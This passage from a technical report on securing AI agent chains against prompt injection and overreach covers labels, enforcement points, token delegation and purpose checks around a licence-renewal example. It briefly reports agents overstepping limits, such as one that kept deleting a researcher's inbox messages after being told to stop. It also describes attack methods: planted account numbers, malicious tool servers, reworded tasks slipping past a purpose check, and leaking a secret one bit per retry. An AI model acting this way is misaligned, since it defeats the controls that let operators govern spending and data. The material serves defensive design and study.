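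With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models, even with no policies in place. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and splitting the handoffs lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these two reductions averaged 13.4 points and less than one point, respectively. The guarantee applies to agents arranged in a tree, where each sub-agent receives instructions from a single parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues have not extended it to shared memory or to agents that message one another freely.

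Paraphrasing by a model can also obscure where text came from. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, therefore gives a reading model's output the combined label of everything the model read and of the decision that led to the reading. A summary of an untrusted page is then untrusted however the model words it. The drawback is that one sentence from a web page makes a ten-page report untrusted.

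An outside party such as the sales agent will not preserve the company's labels. The company can label everything that comes back as untrusted, including a product code that it sent out itself, and check the code against its own copy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from a known sender could justify a less strict label. That may be reasonable for a quote, but it would be too lenient for bank details, because someone who had broken into the supplier's systems might be able to sign false ones.

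Software can mislabel a value even inside one program. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a value's label only in the branch that runs. Suppose a program sets a note to "within budget" and changes it to "over budget" only if the quote exceeds the secret ceiling. If the quote doesn't exceed the ceiling, the note keeps its public label and the program can send it to the supplier. They also found that CaMeL's retries of failed programs can reveal a secret one yes-or-no answer at a time. Thirteen such answers are enough to find any whole-dollar ceiling below $8,192.

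LLMbda is a proposed small programming language in which every operation carries labels forward. A computer-checked proof establishes that, unless a program explicitly endorses something, changing the untrusted inputs cannot affect the trusted results, except by preventing the program from finishing. Companies that stay with CaMeL can reduce the second leak by not retrying a run after a policy refusal, as Peters-Gill and colleagues' version does.

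### When the plan is right and the content is wrong

A label records where a value came from but doesn't guarantee that the value is true. A malicious page can cause the model reading it to produce a false summary, and a legitimate page can describe the wrong edition. In both cases, the program follows its plan with no added steps and still produces a bad result.

Endorsement catches this for values that the company can check, such as a product code or an account number, but some facts have no independent source. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a certain condition when only the seller's description shows whether it does. An agent can still report such a fact to a person as unverified and leave the purchase to them.

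Endorsement also makes the trusted record a more attractive target. If a clerk updates the supplier record from an email, an account number planted in that email becomes trusted and passes every later check. Each change therefore needs its own confirmation, such as a call to the phone number already on file, and no agent should be able to change the record.

### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to decide which sources are trusted and what each tool may do with untrusted data. Willison is wary of any system that leaves this to its users, because even after two decades of working on application security he finds such policies hard to think through. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval, and people start to approve requests without reading them.

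This objection is stronger for a personal assistant than for a company's purchasing chain, where a security team can write the policies once for everyone. There need not be many policies either. Costa and colleagues used three general ones for all the tools in AgentDojo. In LLMbda, every endorsement is an explicit statement in the program, so a reviewer can find each exception by searching the program for endorsements.

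Software can draft some of the rules. In SA-CUA, a model uses the page's structure, with the text removed, to propose which parts of a screen to trust. A later check of the text can only delete proposals. On 160 screens that Seip and colleagues labelled by hand, the resulting rules hid all untrusted free text. When GPT-5.6 Luna proposed the rules, they also hid about 62 per cent of the trusted elements, which helps explain why the agent failed so many harmless tasks. People still had to supply the lists of trusted websites and contacts.

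Four policies would cover most of the renewal:

- **Opening a web page:** the address may contain only information that the supplier may read.
- **Messaging the sales agent:** the same restriction applies to the whole message.
- **Paying:** the account must come from the supplier record, the product code must match the contract register, and the amount must be within the ceiling.
- **Changing the supplier record:** agents may not do this.

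If someone adds a tool without writing a policy for it, the enforcement point should refuse every call to that tool. The chain may then stop working until the security team writes one, but an untested tool cannot spend the company's money before then.

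## Limiting what each tool call may do

The four policies for the renewal protect the company only if the enforcement point between the agents and their tools applies them to every call.

### What the enforcement point receives

For each call, the enforcement point needs the identity of the actor and of whoever it acts for, along with the operation, target and arguments. In the renewal, the payment agent acts for the manager who filed the purchase request. The operation is a payment, the target is the company's bank account, and the arguments include the payee's account number and the amount. Surapani and colleagues add the scope of the delegated authority, the time of the call and the origin of the content that led to it, which data labels can supply.

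Some of these facts must not come from the agent. The manager's approval, for example, has to come from a system that no agent can edit, as it does at a handoff. The enforcement point in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) likewise relies on tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores claims in the model's output.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the underlying principle of complete mediation, which says that a system should check every access to every object. Approving a tool once at the start of a task doesn't satisfy this principle, because the manager may cancel the purchase request while the planner is still negotiating, which would make the payment improper.

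An instruction in the prompt cannot replace the check, because the model may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

Yu and colleagues tested an agent built on a small open-weight model in a simulation of an airline's customer service. Although the agent's prompt included the airline's policy, 66.3 per cent of its calls that changed something broke that policy, or 36.8 per cent on a more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation. On the stricter reading, adding their enforcement point cut the rate to 2.6 per cent. A stronger model would probably break fewer rules, but Surapani and colleagues point out that training gives only a probability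 of compliance, and that relying on it leaves no record of a decision to allow or refuse the call.

### Where to put it

Surapani and colleagues identify six possible positions for an enforcement point. One close to the model has more information about the task, while one close to the resource is harder to bypass.

| Position | What it sees in the renewal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Each call the model proposes | Calls that take another route |
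| In the planner's software | The task, the plan and the sub-agents | Agents that run on different software |
| Around one tool | The account number and the amount | Side effects inside the tool |
| At a gateway in front of the tool servers | The tool, the target and the credential | Why the agent wants to pay |
| Around the running program | Files, processes and network connections | Whether the manager authorised the payment |
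| At the bank | The transfer itself | Everything except the holder of the credential |

The renewal needs at least two of these. A check around the payment tool can compare the account number with the supplier record, and a limit at the bank still applies if an agent finds another way to pay.

The July 2026 version of MCP makes gateways easier to build. According to the Model Context Protocol release notes, each web request now carries the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. The gateway needs only the name to stop the research agent from calling the payment tool, but it also has to read the arguments to tell a $4,200 payment to the supplier from a $400,000 payment to a stranger.

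### Narrowing the tools

1. Remove every tool the task doesn't need. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, and most applications have no easy way to restrict an agent to a safe few.
2. Split broad tools into narrow ones. A general banking tool might transfer money, add payees and change limits. The payment agent needs a tool that pays an approved purchase request and does nothing else.
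3. Write rules on the arguments, such as the account number and the amount.
4. Run code in isolation. If the records agent needs a program to repair a damaged contract file, the program should have access to that file and no network connection.
5. Refuse any call that no rule covers, or that the enforcement point cannot evaluate because, for example, the supplier record is offline.

Isolated agents still need rules limiting what each tool call may do. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) notes that the sandbox held in AISI's hacking exercise, but the agents overreached by using access that it allowed them.

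### A rule for the payment tool

In plain pseudocode, the rule could look like this:

```
pay(request_id, product_code, account, amount)

Allow the call only if:
  - the caller's credential belongs to the payment agent
  - request_id matches an open purchase request that a manager approved
  - product_code equals the code in the contract register for that request
  - account equals the account on file for that request's supplier
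  - amount is above zero and no higher than that request's ceiling

If every condition holds: close the purchase request, then pay.
If any condition fails, or data is missing: pay nothing, log why, return "refused".
```

The table traces two calls through the rule. The second uses the planted account number.

| Condition | Genuine renewal | Planted account |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Payment agent: pass | Payment agent: pass |
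| Purchase request | Open and approved: pass | Open and approved: pass |
| Product code | Matches the register: pass | Matches the register: pass |
| Account | Matches the supplier record: pass | Differs from the supplier record: **fail** |
| Amount | $4,200: pass | $4,200: pass |
| Result | The company pays the supplier | The company pays nobody |

The software closes the purchase request before it pays, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both pass. If the bank then rejects the transfer, someone has to reopen the request.

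The message an agent receives after a refusal also matters. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides three responses to a blocked call: end the run, ask the user or return an error message. The default message explains the refusal and asks the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps when an agent has mistyped a file name, but after a refused payment it might encourage the agent to look for a way around the limit. A refused payment should instead stop the renewal and be reported to the manager. The refusal should also not mention the ceiling, because the planner could pass it on to the sales agent.

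### Who writes the rules

Engineers can write the payment rule once and use it for every renewal. Anyone can review it, and no model has to interpret it. However, *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule that always gives the same answer can still give a wrong one, for instance because its author forgot an exception.

A model can draft access rules from a company's written policy, but the drafts need checking. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model wrote the rules directly, 62.5 per cent of those meant to forbid something were wrong. Some forbade nothing. Another common fault was turning a phrase such as "the assigned nurse" into a rule that admitted every nurse.

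Drafts can also be too strict. One of Yu and colleagues' drafts required the agent to authenticate customers before any action. This blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate them, so no conversation could start. Their software checks each draft against the list of tools and the arguments those tools accept, without using a model. It repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the drafts for the airline and 13 per cent for a retailer.

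Yu and colleagues also replayed the finished rules on records of earlier runs. In the domain they used for development, the replay exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9 per cent of one tool's calls in successful runs. A company could replay its payment rule on last year's renewals before switching it on.

Progent instead has a model write rules for each task. The model sees the user's request and the available tools, but no outside text, and writes rules that allow particular tools with particular arguments. Ordinary software blocks every call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, and P′ is the proposal, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether

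A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

New rules take effect at once if they allow nothing that the old ones didn't. Otherwise they need approval. Hostile text may trick the model into proposing wider rules, but these have no effect until a person or program approves them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an attack in a tool's output could lead Progent to relax its constraints. That is still possible if the company approves every proposal automatically.

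Shi and colleagues tested that setting with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent even though the system accepted every proposal. The initial rules alone reduced it to 2.5 per cent, and human review reduced it to zero. Only 6 per cent of the updates would have needed approval. On ASB, another set of agent tasks with attacks built in, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Yu and colleagues, citing the second version of *Progent*, report that it lowered the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent.

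Progent did less well when Yu and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using one small open-weight model both to act as the agent and to write the rules. The attack success rate fell from 46.5 to 5.6 per cent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 79.2 to 62.5 per cent. With Yu and colleagues' own fixed rules, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 70.8 per cent of harmless tasks. Yu and colleagues are promoting a competing system, and with only 16 harmless tasks, the difference in task success between the two is not statistically significant.

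Of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent, 12 came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. The request gave the model no basis for restricting the payee, so Progent allowed payments to the attacker's account. A manager's request to renew a licence would leave the same gap, because it doesn't name an account either.

Tool makers can supply defaults. MCP lets them attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data. A tool without hints is treated by default as one that may change or destroy things, according to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026). But a dishonest maker can label a destructive tool as read-only. *AgentBound* (2025) proposes a stronger default, a manifest that comes with each server and lists the files, network connections and other resources the server may use. Software enforces the list, but someone still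 has to judge whether the maker has asked for too much.

Letting users set their own standing rules may protect them less than asking them about every action. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Those who set standing rules blocked a share of overreaching actions 20 percentage points lower than those who decided on each action separately. The standing-rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group did so because the person approved them when asked.

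For the renewal, engineers should write the payment rule, and a model could restrict less important tools, such as the research agent's browser. Progent supports this combination because rules written for one task cannot allow anything that its fixed rules forbid.

### Admitting and updating tools

The payment rule is useless if the tool does something other than pay. The company should therefore approve a particular version of each tool and keep a copy of its description and accepted arguments. Webb's *MCP Security Best Practices* recommends pinning server versions and comparing these details after an update. If anything differs, the enforcement point can block the tool until someone reviews the change.

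According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, nearly all MCP applications enable new tools automatically, so a server that adds a tool for deleting files gives it to every connected agent. Pinning a tool's description doesn't prevent changes to its code. If the supplier or another company runs the server, it can change the code and leave the description the same.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, describe a system that checks whether a server behaves as its description promises. It works in three stages:

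1. Before real use, it calls the server's tools with invented data, and a model judges whether the results fit the descriptions.
2. During use, it runs the server in isolation, blocks access to files and network addresses outside a set scope, and records what the server does.
3. After a number of calls, it compares recent behaviour with earlier behaviour to catch a server that has changed.

In tests with 76 malicious servers and six models, the system raised the average share of cases in which agents avoided harm from 10.05 to 95.30 per cent. The later stages mattered most against servers that turned malicious after approval. The calls with invented data caught between 2 and 55 per cent of these attacks, depending on the model.

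MCPShield wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of harmless servers with GPT-4o-mini, but 29 per cent with Qwen3-235B. The invented calls also carry a marker that identifies them as tests, so a malicious server might be programmed to behave well whenever it receives one. Zhou and colleagues studied servers that run on the user's own machine, where software can observe files and connections. A company cannot monitor a remote server this way.

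*My Credentials, Please* (2026) explains that a local server typically runs with all of the user's file permissions, and that approving a tool call does not limit which files the server opens. If the contract search runs on a buyer's laptop, an attacker who influences the file name in a call may be able to read the buyer's saved passwords. The operating system should restrict that server to the contract folder. This restriction has to be in place before the server first runs, because malicious code can run at startup, as it did in the fake reward-point servers on GitHub.

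### What MCP and the large platforms provide

The Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Tools* (2026), and its accompanying guidance, *Security Best Practices*, distinguish requirements from recommendations. In the table, the client is the part of the agent's application that connects to a server.

| Party | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, clean outputs, reject tokens issued for other services | Tell subscribed clients when the list of tools changes, if it has declared that it can |
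| Client | Distrust hints from untrusted servers; show the full command before a one-click installation of a local server | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs, check results, set time limits, keep logs, run local servers in a sandbox |

Most of the protections that matter to the company are in the last cell, and an application can follow the specification without them. MCP's general principles state that users must consent to all operations, but the page on tools only recommends asking them. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) attributes the small number of firm requirements to MCP's need to work with many different kinds of agent. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July version moves even more of the enforcement to companies and their developers. The requirements on servers are useful when the server's owner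 is honest, but an attacker who runs a server can ignore them.

Cloud platforms supply some of the missing enforcement. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon's platform can limit an agent to certain groups of actions, Google's can tie a credential to a single tool, and Microsoft's can give an agent a role with restricted access. These controls can block the research agent's access to the bank, but they do not establish which manager's request justifies a payment.

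Coding agents offer more detailed settings. According to Yan, Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules for tools, commands, file paths and web domains, while Codex combines approval settings and fixed policies with a sandbox. A company still has to decide on the rules. No platform could include the payment rule by default, because that rule depends on the company's own supplier record.

### How the limits fail

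A rule may be broad enough to permit an attack. Yu and colleagues' banking rule allowed payments to anyone the user had named or had paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent a familiar payee the money the attacker had requested. A renewal rule that accepted any registered supplier would have the same gap, so the payment rule ties the account to the supplier in the purchase request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within what the task requires, such as a web page that persuades an agent to prefer one acceptable product over another.

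Rules can also be so narrow that staff switch them off. Yu and colleagues' rule refused a legitimate bill because the payee's account appeared only in the bill. In the renewal, a supplier that has changed banks will fail the check until someone updates its record. If the licence expires that evening, staff may be tempted to give the payment agent back its old unlimited credential. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking for approval too often has a similar effect, because people start to grant broad permissions that the system saves for later use. It is safer to let a named person approve an exception for one purchase request, and to correct any condition that repeatedly causes such refusals.

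Finally, a call may reach the bank without passing through the enforcement point. Users can add Progent to an existing agent by routing the agent's MCP traffic through a separate program, but Shi and colleagues note that this program cannot check calls to tools built into the agent. If the payment agent has a built-in command line and the bank credential, it could contact the bank directly.

The remedy is to keep the credential away from the agents. Bhushan recommends a gateway that adds a short-lived credential only after the call has passed its checks. A payment request that takes another route arrives at the bank without a valid credential, and the bank refuses it. The company can check that this works by comparing the bank statement with the enforcement point's log. Any payment by the agents without a matching log entry bypassed the enforcement point.

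## Passing on authority at a handoff

The payment rule accepts a call only if the caller's credential belongs to the payment agent. The usual mistake at a handoff is to forward the user's access token, a piece of data that services accept as proof of permission. In this case, the planner receives the manager's token when the manager signs in, then forwards it to the payment agent. When the payment agent presents the token, the payment system cannot tell the agent from the manager and rejects the call. If the company relaxes the rule to let such calls through, the log will record that the manager made the payment.

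Forwarding the token also passes on all the authority it carries. If a manager can approve purchase requests for a whole department, the payment agent receives that power even when it only needs to pay for one licence. It could then approve a request that the planner invented, and the enforcement point would treat the approval as genuine. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions from end to end.

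### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is the most widely used framework for giving software limited access on a user's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. Under impersonation, the agent receives some or all of the manager's rights, and services that receive its token see only the manager. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the agent is acting for the manager.

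Even with impersonation, the server that issues the token can restrict it to certain actions, a short period or a single use. But a token that names every agent in a chain can still let the last one do everything the manager can. At each handoff, a company therefore has to decide separately how much the actor may do and whether the next system can identify it.

### Exchanging one token for another

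Token exchange deals mainly with the first. In the renewal, it could work like this:

1. The planner sends the company's authorisation server two tokens. The subject token identifies the manager, and the actor token identifies the planner. The planner also names the service it wants to use and the scope it wants.
2. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy.
3. The server issues a new token with the manager as subject and the planner as actor.
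4. At the next handoff, the payment agent exchanges that token for another, and the server moves the planner one level down.

The payment agent ends up with a signed token whose decoded contents might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1796752800,
  "scope": "pay",
  "sub": "manager@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
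    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The `iss` field names the server that issued the token, and `aud` names the service that should accept it. The `exp` field gives the expiry time, 18:00 on the day of the renewal, as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The subject, `sub`, is the manager. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, the payment agent, and the field nested inside it identifies the planner, which acted earlier.

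The nested fields record the chain but do not limit it. The standard allows a server to issue a narrower token at each exchange but does not require it to. In the standard's example of delegation, the new token has the same scope as the original and expires 59 minutes after the original does. A server that followed this example at every handoff would let authority outlast the manager's grant.

The standard also forbids a service from basing its access decisions on earlier actors, whose names are included only for information. Suppose the company wants to refuse any payment whose chain includes the research agent, because that agent reads the open web. The payment system would break the standard if it used the nested fields to apply this rule, so the authorisation server would have to refuse the exchange instead.

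A broad request can also produce more authority than anyone intended. If the planner requests a single token to read and write at both the contract store and the payment system, that token would let it change contracts as well as read them. Using a separate token for each service would allow the planner to read contracts without being able to change them. The manager's token can include a `may_act` field naming who may act for the manager, but this field doesn't limit what that actor can do.

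### Credentials that can only narrow

Attenuation requires a credential that its holder can restrict but not widen. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds one from HMAC, a standard cryptographic function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Only someone with the key can produce the code, and nobody can work out the key from the code.

A macaroon is a list of conditions, called caveats, with one code at the end. The payment system starts with a secret key K and computes a chain of codes, using each code as the key for the next:

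```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 5000")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 4800")
```

The planner receives the identifier, the first caveat and s1. To narrow the grant, it adds the second caveat, computes s2 and passes on the whole list with s2 in place of s1. It can do this without contacting the payment system. The payment agent cannot remove the lower limit, because a macaroon without that caveat needs the code s1, which the payment agent never received. When the macaroon comes back with a payment request, the payment system recomputes the chain from K and checks that every caveat holds. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the purchase request is still open.

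Only a system with the secret key can verify a macaroon, so a company that wants several services to check the same macaroon has to share the key with them, and any of those services could then forge new ones. A macaroon is also a bearer credential, so anyone with a copy can use it unless a caveat prevents this.

Biscuit, an open-source token format, removes the first drawback by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block with a private key, each holder can append further blocks, and any service can verify the resulting token with the issuer's public key. A service allows an operation only if the operation satisfies the conditions in every block.

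Biscuit also replaces macaroon caveats with a small logic language. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon caveat is essentially a string of bytes, so each developer must invent a way to write and test conditions. With a shared language, a planner can limit the payment amount in a form that another developer's payment system can evaluate, provided that both use the same names for the facts involved.

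A Biscuit is still a bearer token. A holder can seal it so that no one can add further restrictions, but an agent could still copy a sealed token to another agent. To make such copies useless, a block has to specify who may present the token. Certified's *Authorization Model*, the documentation of a tool that issues certificates and tokens, gives an example of a token that works only if the caller has proved that it is a service named "planner". The payment system then needs to verify the caller's identity separately from the token.

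### The Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit does not specify how a service finds an agent's public key or where the token goes in an MCP or A2A message. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which specifies both. A long-lived agent publishes its key at a web address under its owner's domain. A short-lived sub-agent uses its public key as its name, so a planner can create one for a single task without registering it anywhere.

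For a chain with several handoffs, the protocol uses a Biscuit token with three kinds of block:

- **Root block:** the person or system that starts the task signs the initial scope, budget, expiry time and maximum number of handoffs.
- **Delegation block:** each agent that passes on authority names the recipient, narrows the grant, gives a reason and signs the block with its own key.
- **Completion block:** the last agent can record the result and its cost.

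Verification fails if a delegation block adds a tool, raises the budget or extends the expiry time. In OAuth token exchange, a server can record the original chain by including the nested actor fields, so Prakash's objection that the exchange keeps no such record is too strong. A better argument for the new protocol is that an agent can narrow a grant itself, whereas in OAuth only the authorisation server can do so.

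Prakash tested six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but not a handoff beyond the limit or one with no stated reason. The verifier is ordinary software that should return the same result for the same attack every time, so this is closer to six successful tests than to 600. The comparison also favours the new protocol, because ordinary tokens have no rules that limit handoffs or require a reason for them.

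The speed measurements are more informative. In ten runs in which one agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated work to another, the protocol added an average of 2.4 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds. All of Prakash's tests ran on a single machine, so they leave out the time it takes to fetch keys over a real network. The protocol relies on tokens that expire in under an hour and has no working way to cancel them sooner.

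### The manager's grant

Suppose the manager grants the planner authority to pay up to $5,000 until 18:00. The sales agent quotes $4,200, and the planner allows some room for tax. It passes on authority for one payment of up to $4,800 to this supplier until 17:15, and forbids any further handoff. In simplified form, the token contains:

```
Root block, signed by the purchasing system for the manager
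  recipient:      planner
  action:         pay
  amount:         up to $5,000
  expires:        18:00
  handoffs left:  1

Delegation block, signed by the planner
  recipient:      payment agent
  action:         pay, once
  amount:         up to $4,800
  payee:          the supplier's account on file
  expires:        17:15
  handoffs left:  0
  reason:         renew the licence in the purchase request
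```

The table shows what happens to later requests. Each row except the second assumes that the company has not yet paid.

| Time | Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:40 | The payment agent pays the supplier $4,200 | Allowed | It satisfies both blocks |
| 16:45 | The payment agent pays the supplier another $4,200 | Refused if the payment system counts payments | The planner granted one payment |
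| 16:50 | The payment agent pays the supplier $4,900 | Refused | The manager's limit allows it, but the planner's does not |
| 16:55 | The payment agent pays $4,200 to the planted account | Refused | The payee is not the supplier's account on file |
| 17:00 | The payment agent adds a block with a $6,000 limit and pays $5,500 | Refused | A new block cannot widen the earlier ones |
| 17:05 | The payment agent gives the token to the research agent, which tries to pay | Refused | The token names the payment agent and allows no more handoffs |
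| 17:30 | The payment agent pays the supplier $4,200 | Refused | The planner's grant ended at 17:15 |
| 17:35 | The planner issues a new grant until 17:50, and the payment agent pays $4,200 | Allowed | The manager's grant lasts until 18:00 |

The repeated payment at 16:45 is the most likely of these to be missed. A token does not change when an agent uses it, so the payment system has to record that it has already accepted one payment. In Prakash's protocol, the budget is a limit on each token, not a running balance. The verifier checks that the declared budget is not negative, and the software running the agents has to add up what they spend.

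Counting the uses of each token is not enough either, because the planner can pass on the same authority again with a new token. The new grant at 17:35 is legitimate and useful if, for example, the bank was offline at 17:15. But if the planner wrongly treats the first payment as failed, the new grant could lead to a second payment. The payment rule prevents this by allowing only one payment for each purchase request.

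The token also contains the $5,000 ceiling in readable form, so the agents' software should store the token where no model can read it and never send it to the supplier. The planner's model can choose $4,800 without knowing the ceiling, because software can reject the handoff if the figure is too high.

### AGENTCAP

The Agent Identity Protocol leaves much to the software that receives the token. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that includes this software and requires no changes to the tools themselves. Each time an agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a short-lived signed token for that call. A gateway checks the token and the number of uses left before forwarding the call, so it would refuse the repeated payment.

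An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If the original token covers action a on resource r, with b calls left, expiry time e and d further handoffs allowed, the new token has to satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The planner could therefore pass on permission for one call, valid until 17:15, with no further handoffs. It could not reduce the payment limit from $5,000 to $4,800, because the amount is not one of the limits that shrink at a handoff. The company would have to enforce the lower limit in the payment tool. AGENTCAP does block a payment if the account number came only from a source that the policy labels as untrusted, which would stop a payment to the planted number.

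Suresh and Gao tested the system on all of AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of agent tasks with attacks built in. The last column shows how much the share of harmless tasks completed fell when there was no attack.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks, unprotected → protected | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points |
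| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 2.0 points |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the agent completed 78.4 per cent of harmless tasks under AGENTCAP and 68.0 per cent under Progent, with about the same attack success rate. Suresh and Gao wrote fixed policies in advance for each group of tasks, whereas Progent's rules were written by a model. Some of the attacks that succeeded against AGENTCAP used arguments or data fields that its policies did not cover. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

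These results provide good evidence for checking each call but little about handoffs, because the two benchmarks test how an agent uses its tools. The evidence on delegation comes from two small scenarios, in which the system refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a chain of three handoffs took about 0.15 milliseconds. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work.

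### SentinelAgent and the purpose of a task

Every limit so far concerns what an agent may do. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), designed for US federal agencies, also tries to verify that a delegated task still serves the purpose of the original request. Agents cannot sign their own delegation tokens and must request each one from a central service, which rejects any scope wider than the parent's.

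The service checks the purpose in three steps:

1. It rejects the task if the description contains a forbidden word, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model judges whether the description contradicts the original goal.
3. If the model finds a contradiction but the description contains a harmless-sounding word such as "verify" or "calculate", and no forbidden word, the service accepts the task anyway.

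The last step reduces false alarms, since the model tends to misclassify a change of topic as a contradiction. It also gives an attacker an easy way to get past the check. A task to "verify the supplier's new account by paying the fee" might pass even if the model had correctly flagged it.

Before further training, the model caught 1.7 per cent of malicious descriptions. After Patil trained it on 190 examples of government delegation, the rate rose to 88.3 per cent in cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from its training. But the purpose check caught only 3 of 23 carefully reworded attacks. Wording clearly affects the central service's judgement of purpose, even though Patil describes the service as immune to prompt injection because it does not treat text as instructions. That claim may be true of its scope checks.

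SentinelAgent has two further checks that do not depend on purpose. One blocks any call not on a list of permitted operations, and the other blocks any type of output not on a second list. In a test of 516 scenarios, including 150 attacks, the full system caught every attack and raised no false alarms. These two checks achieved the same result without the purpose check, but the purpose check can stop an attack earlier, before the agent receives a token.

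Patil designed both the system and the test, and acknowledges choosing attack categories that the three checks could catch. The system blocked all 45 attacks in a separate set that used different methods, such as altered web paths and synonyms for forbidden outputs. Patil also examined the properties other than purpose with a model checker, software that explores every state a formal design can reach. It found no violation in 2.7 million states. This supports the design, though a programming error could still break the real service.

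The central service makes every handoff easier to see, because none can happen without it, but an attacker who takes it over controls all delegation. Patil suggests requiring signatures from two of three copies of the service, and tested this in a simulation. Biscuit has no such service to attack during the chain, but the company may not learn of a handoff until somebody uses the token.

### Wrong payments within the limits

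A narrow token still allows a wrong payment that is within its limits. If the planner has asked for the wrong edition, the payment agent can pay the right supplier $4,200 at 16:40 and satisfy both blocks. Prakash lists misuse within the granted scope among the problems the protocol does not address.

Narrowing the payment agent's authority does reduce the cost of such mistakes. The agent can lose at most $4,800, rather than the $400,000 in the company's account, and the money goes to a supplier that the company can ask for a refund. The payment rule's check on the product code would still catch an accidental mix-up between editions.

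A limit can be too tight. If the planner had set the maximum at exactly $4,200 and the final invoice included tax, the payment would fail and the manager would have to deal with it. A margin of $600 lets an attacker or a dishonest supplier take at most $600 more than the quote. Over a year, such losses may cost less than the interruptions.

### Purpose in ordinary language

Patil argues that no exact test of purpose is practical when people and agents describe tasks freely. Patil supports this partly by analogy with a theorem that no program can decide what every other program does, but does not claim that the theorem applies directly. The more persuasive evidence is eight task descriptions that each have an innocent and a harmful reading. For example, an agency might "compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" to support veterans or to sell their data to insurers. Because the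 words are the same in both cases, even a better language model could not tell them apart without more information about what happens next.

The other two systems do less with an agent's stated purpose. In the Agent Identity Protocol, a delegation block must state a reason, but any non-blank text is accepted. The reason helps someone reading the record later but does not stop a dishonest agent. AGENTCAP makes the agent choose a purpose from a fixed list for each tool. Suresh and Gao accept that the agent may choose dishonestly, so the choice only prevents a token issued for one purpose from being used for another.

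The best response is to express as much of the purpose as possible as facts that software can compare, as the payment rule does. Some tasks can't be expressed this way. If the manager asks an agent to negotiate the best terms, no token can establish whether it did, so a person has to judge the result.

### Services that cannot read the tokens

Most services do not yet accept credentials of this kind, so the company's bank is unlikely to evaluate a Biscuit block written by a planner. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic in which none of about 2,000 MCP servers had any authentication. In *Macaroons*, a talk for security professionals, Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

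The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, lists versions of Biscuit for Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript, and reviewed the project's progress in July 2026. Space and Time's *About Biscuit Authorization* describes a data platform that accepts Biscuit tokens for access to database tables. But a few such services do not help a company whose supplier and bank use a different system.

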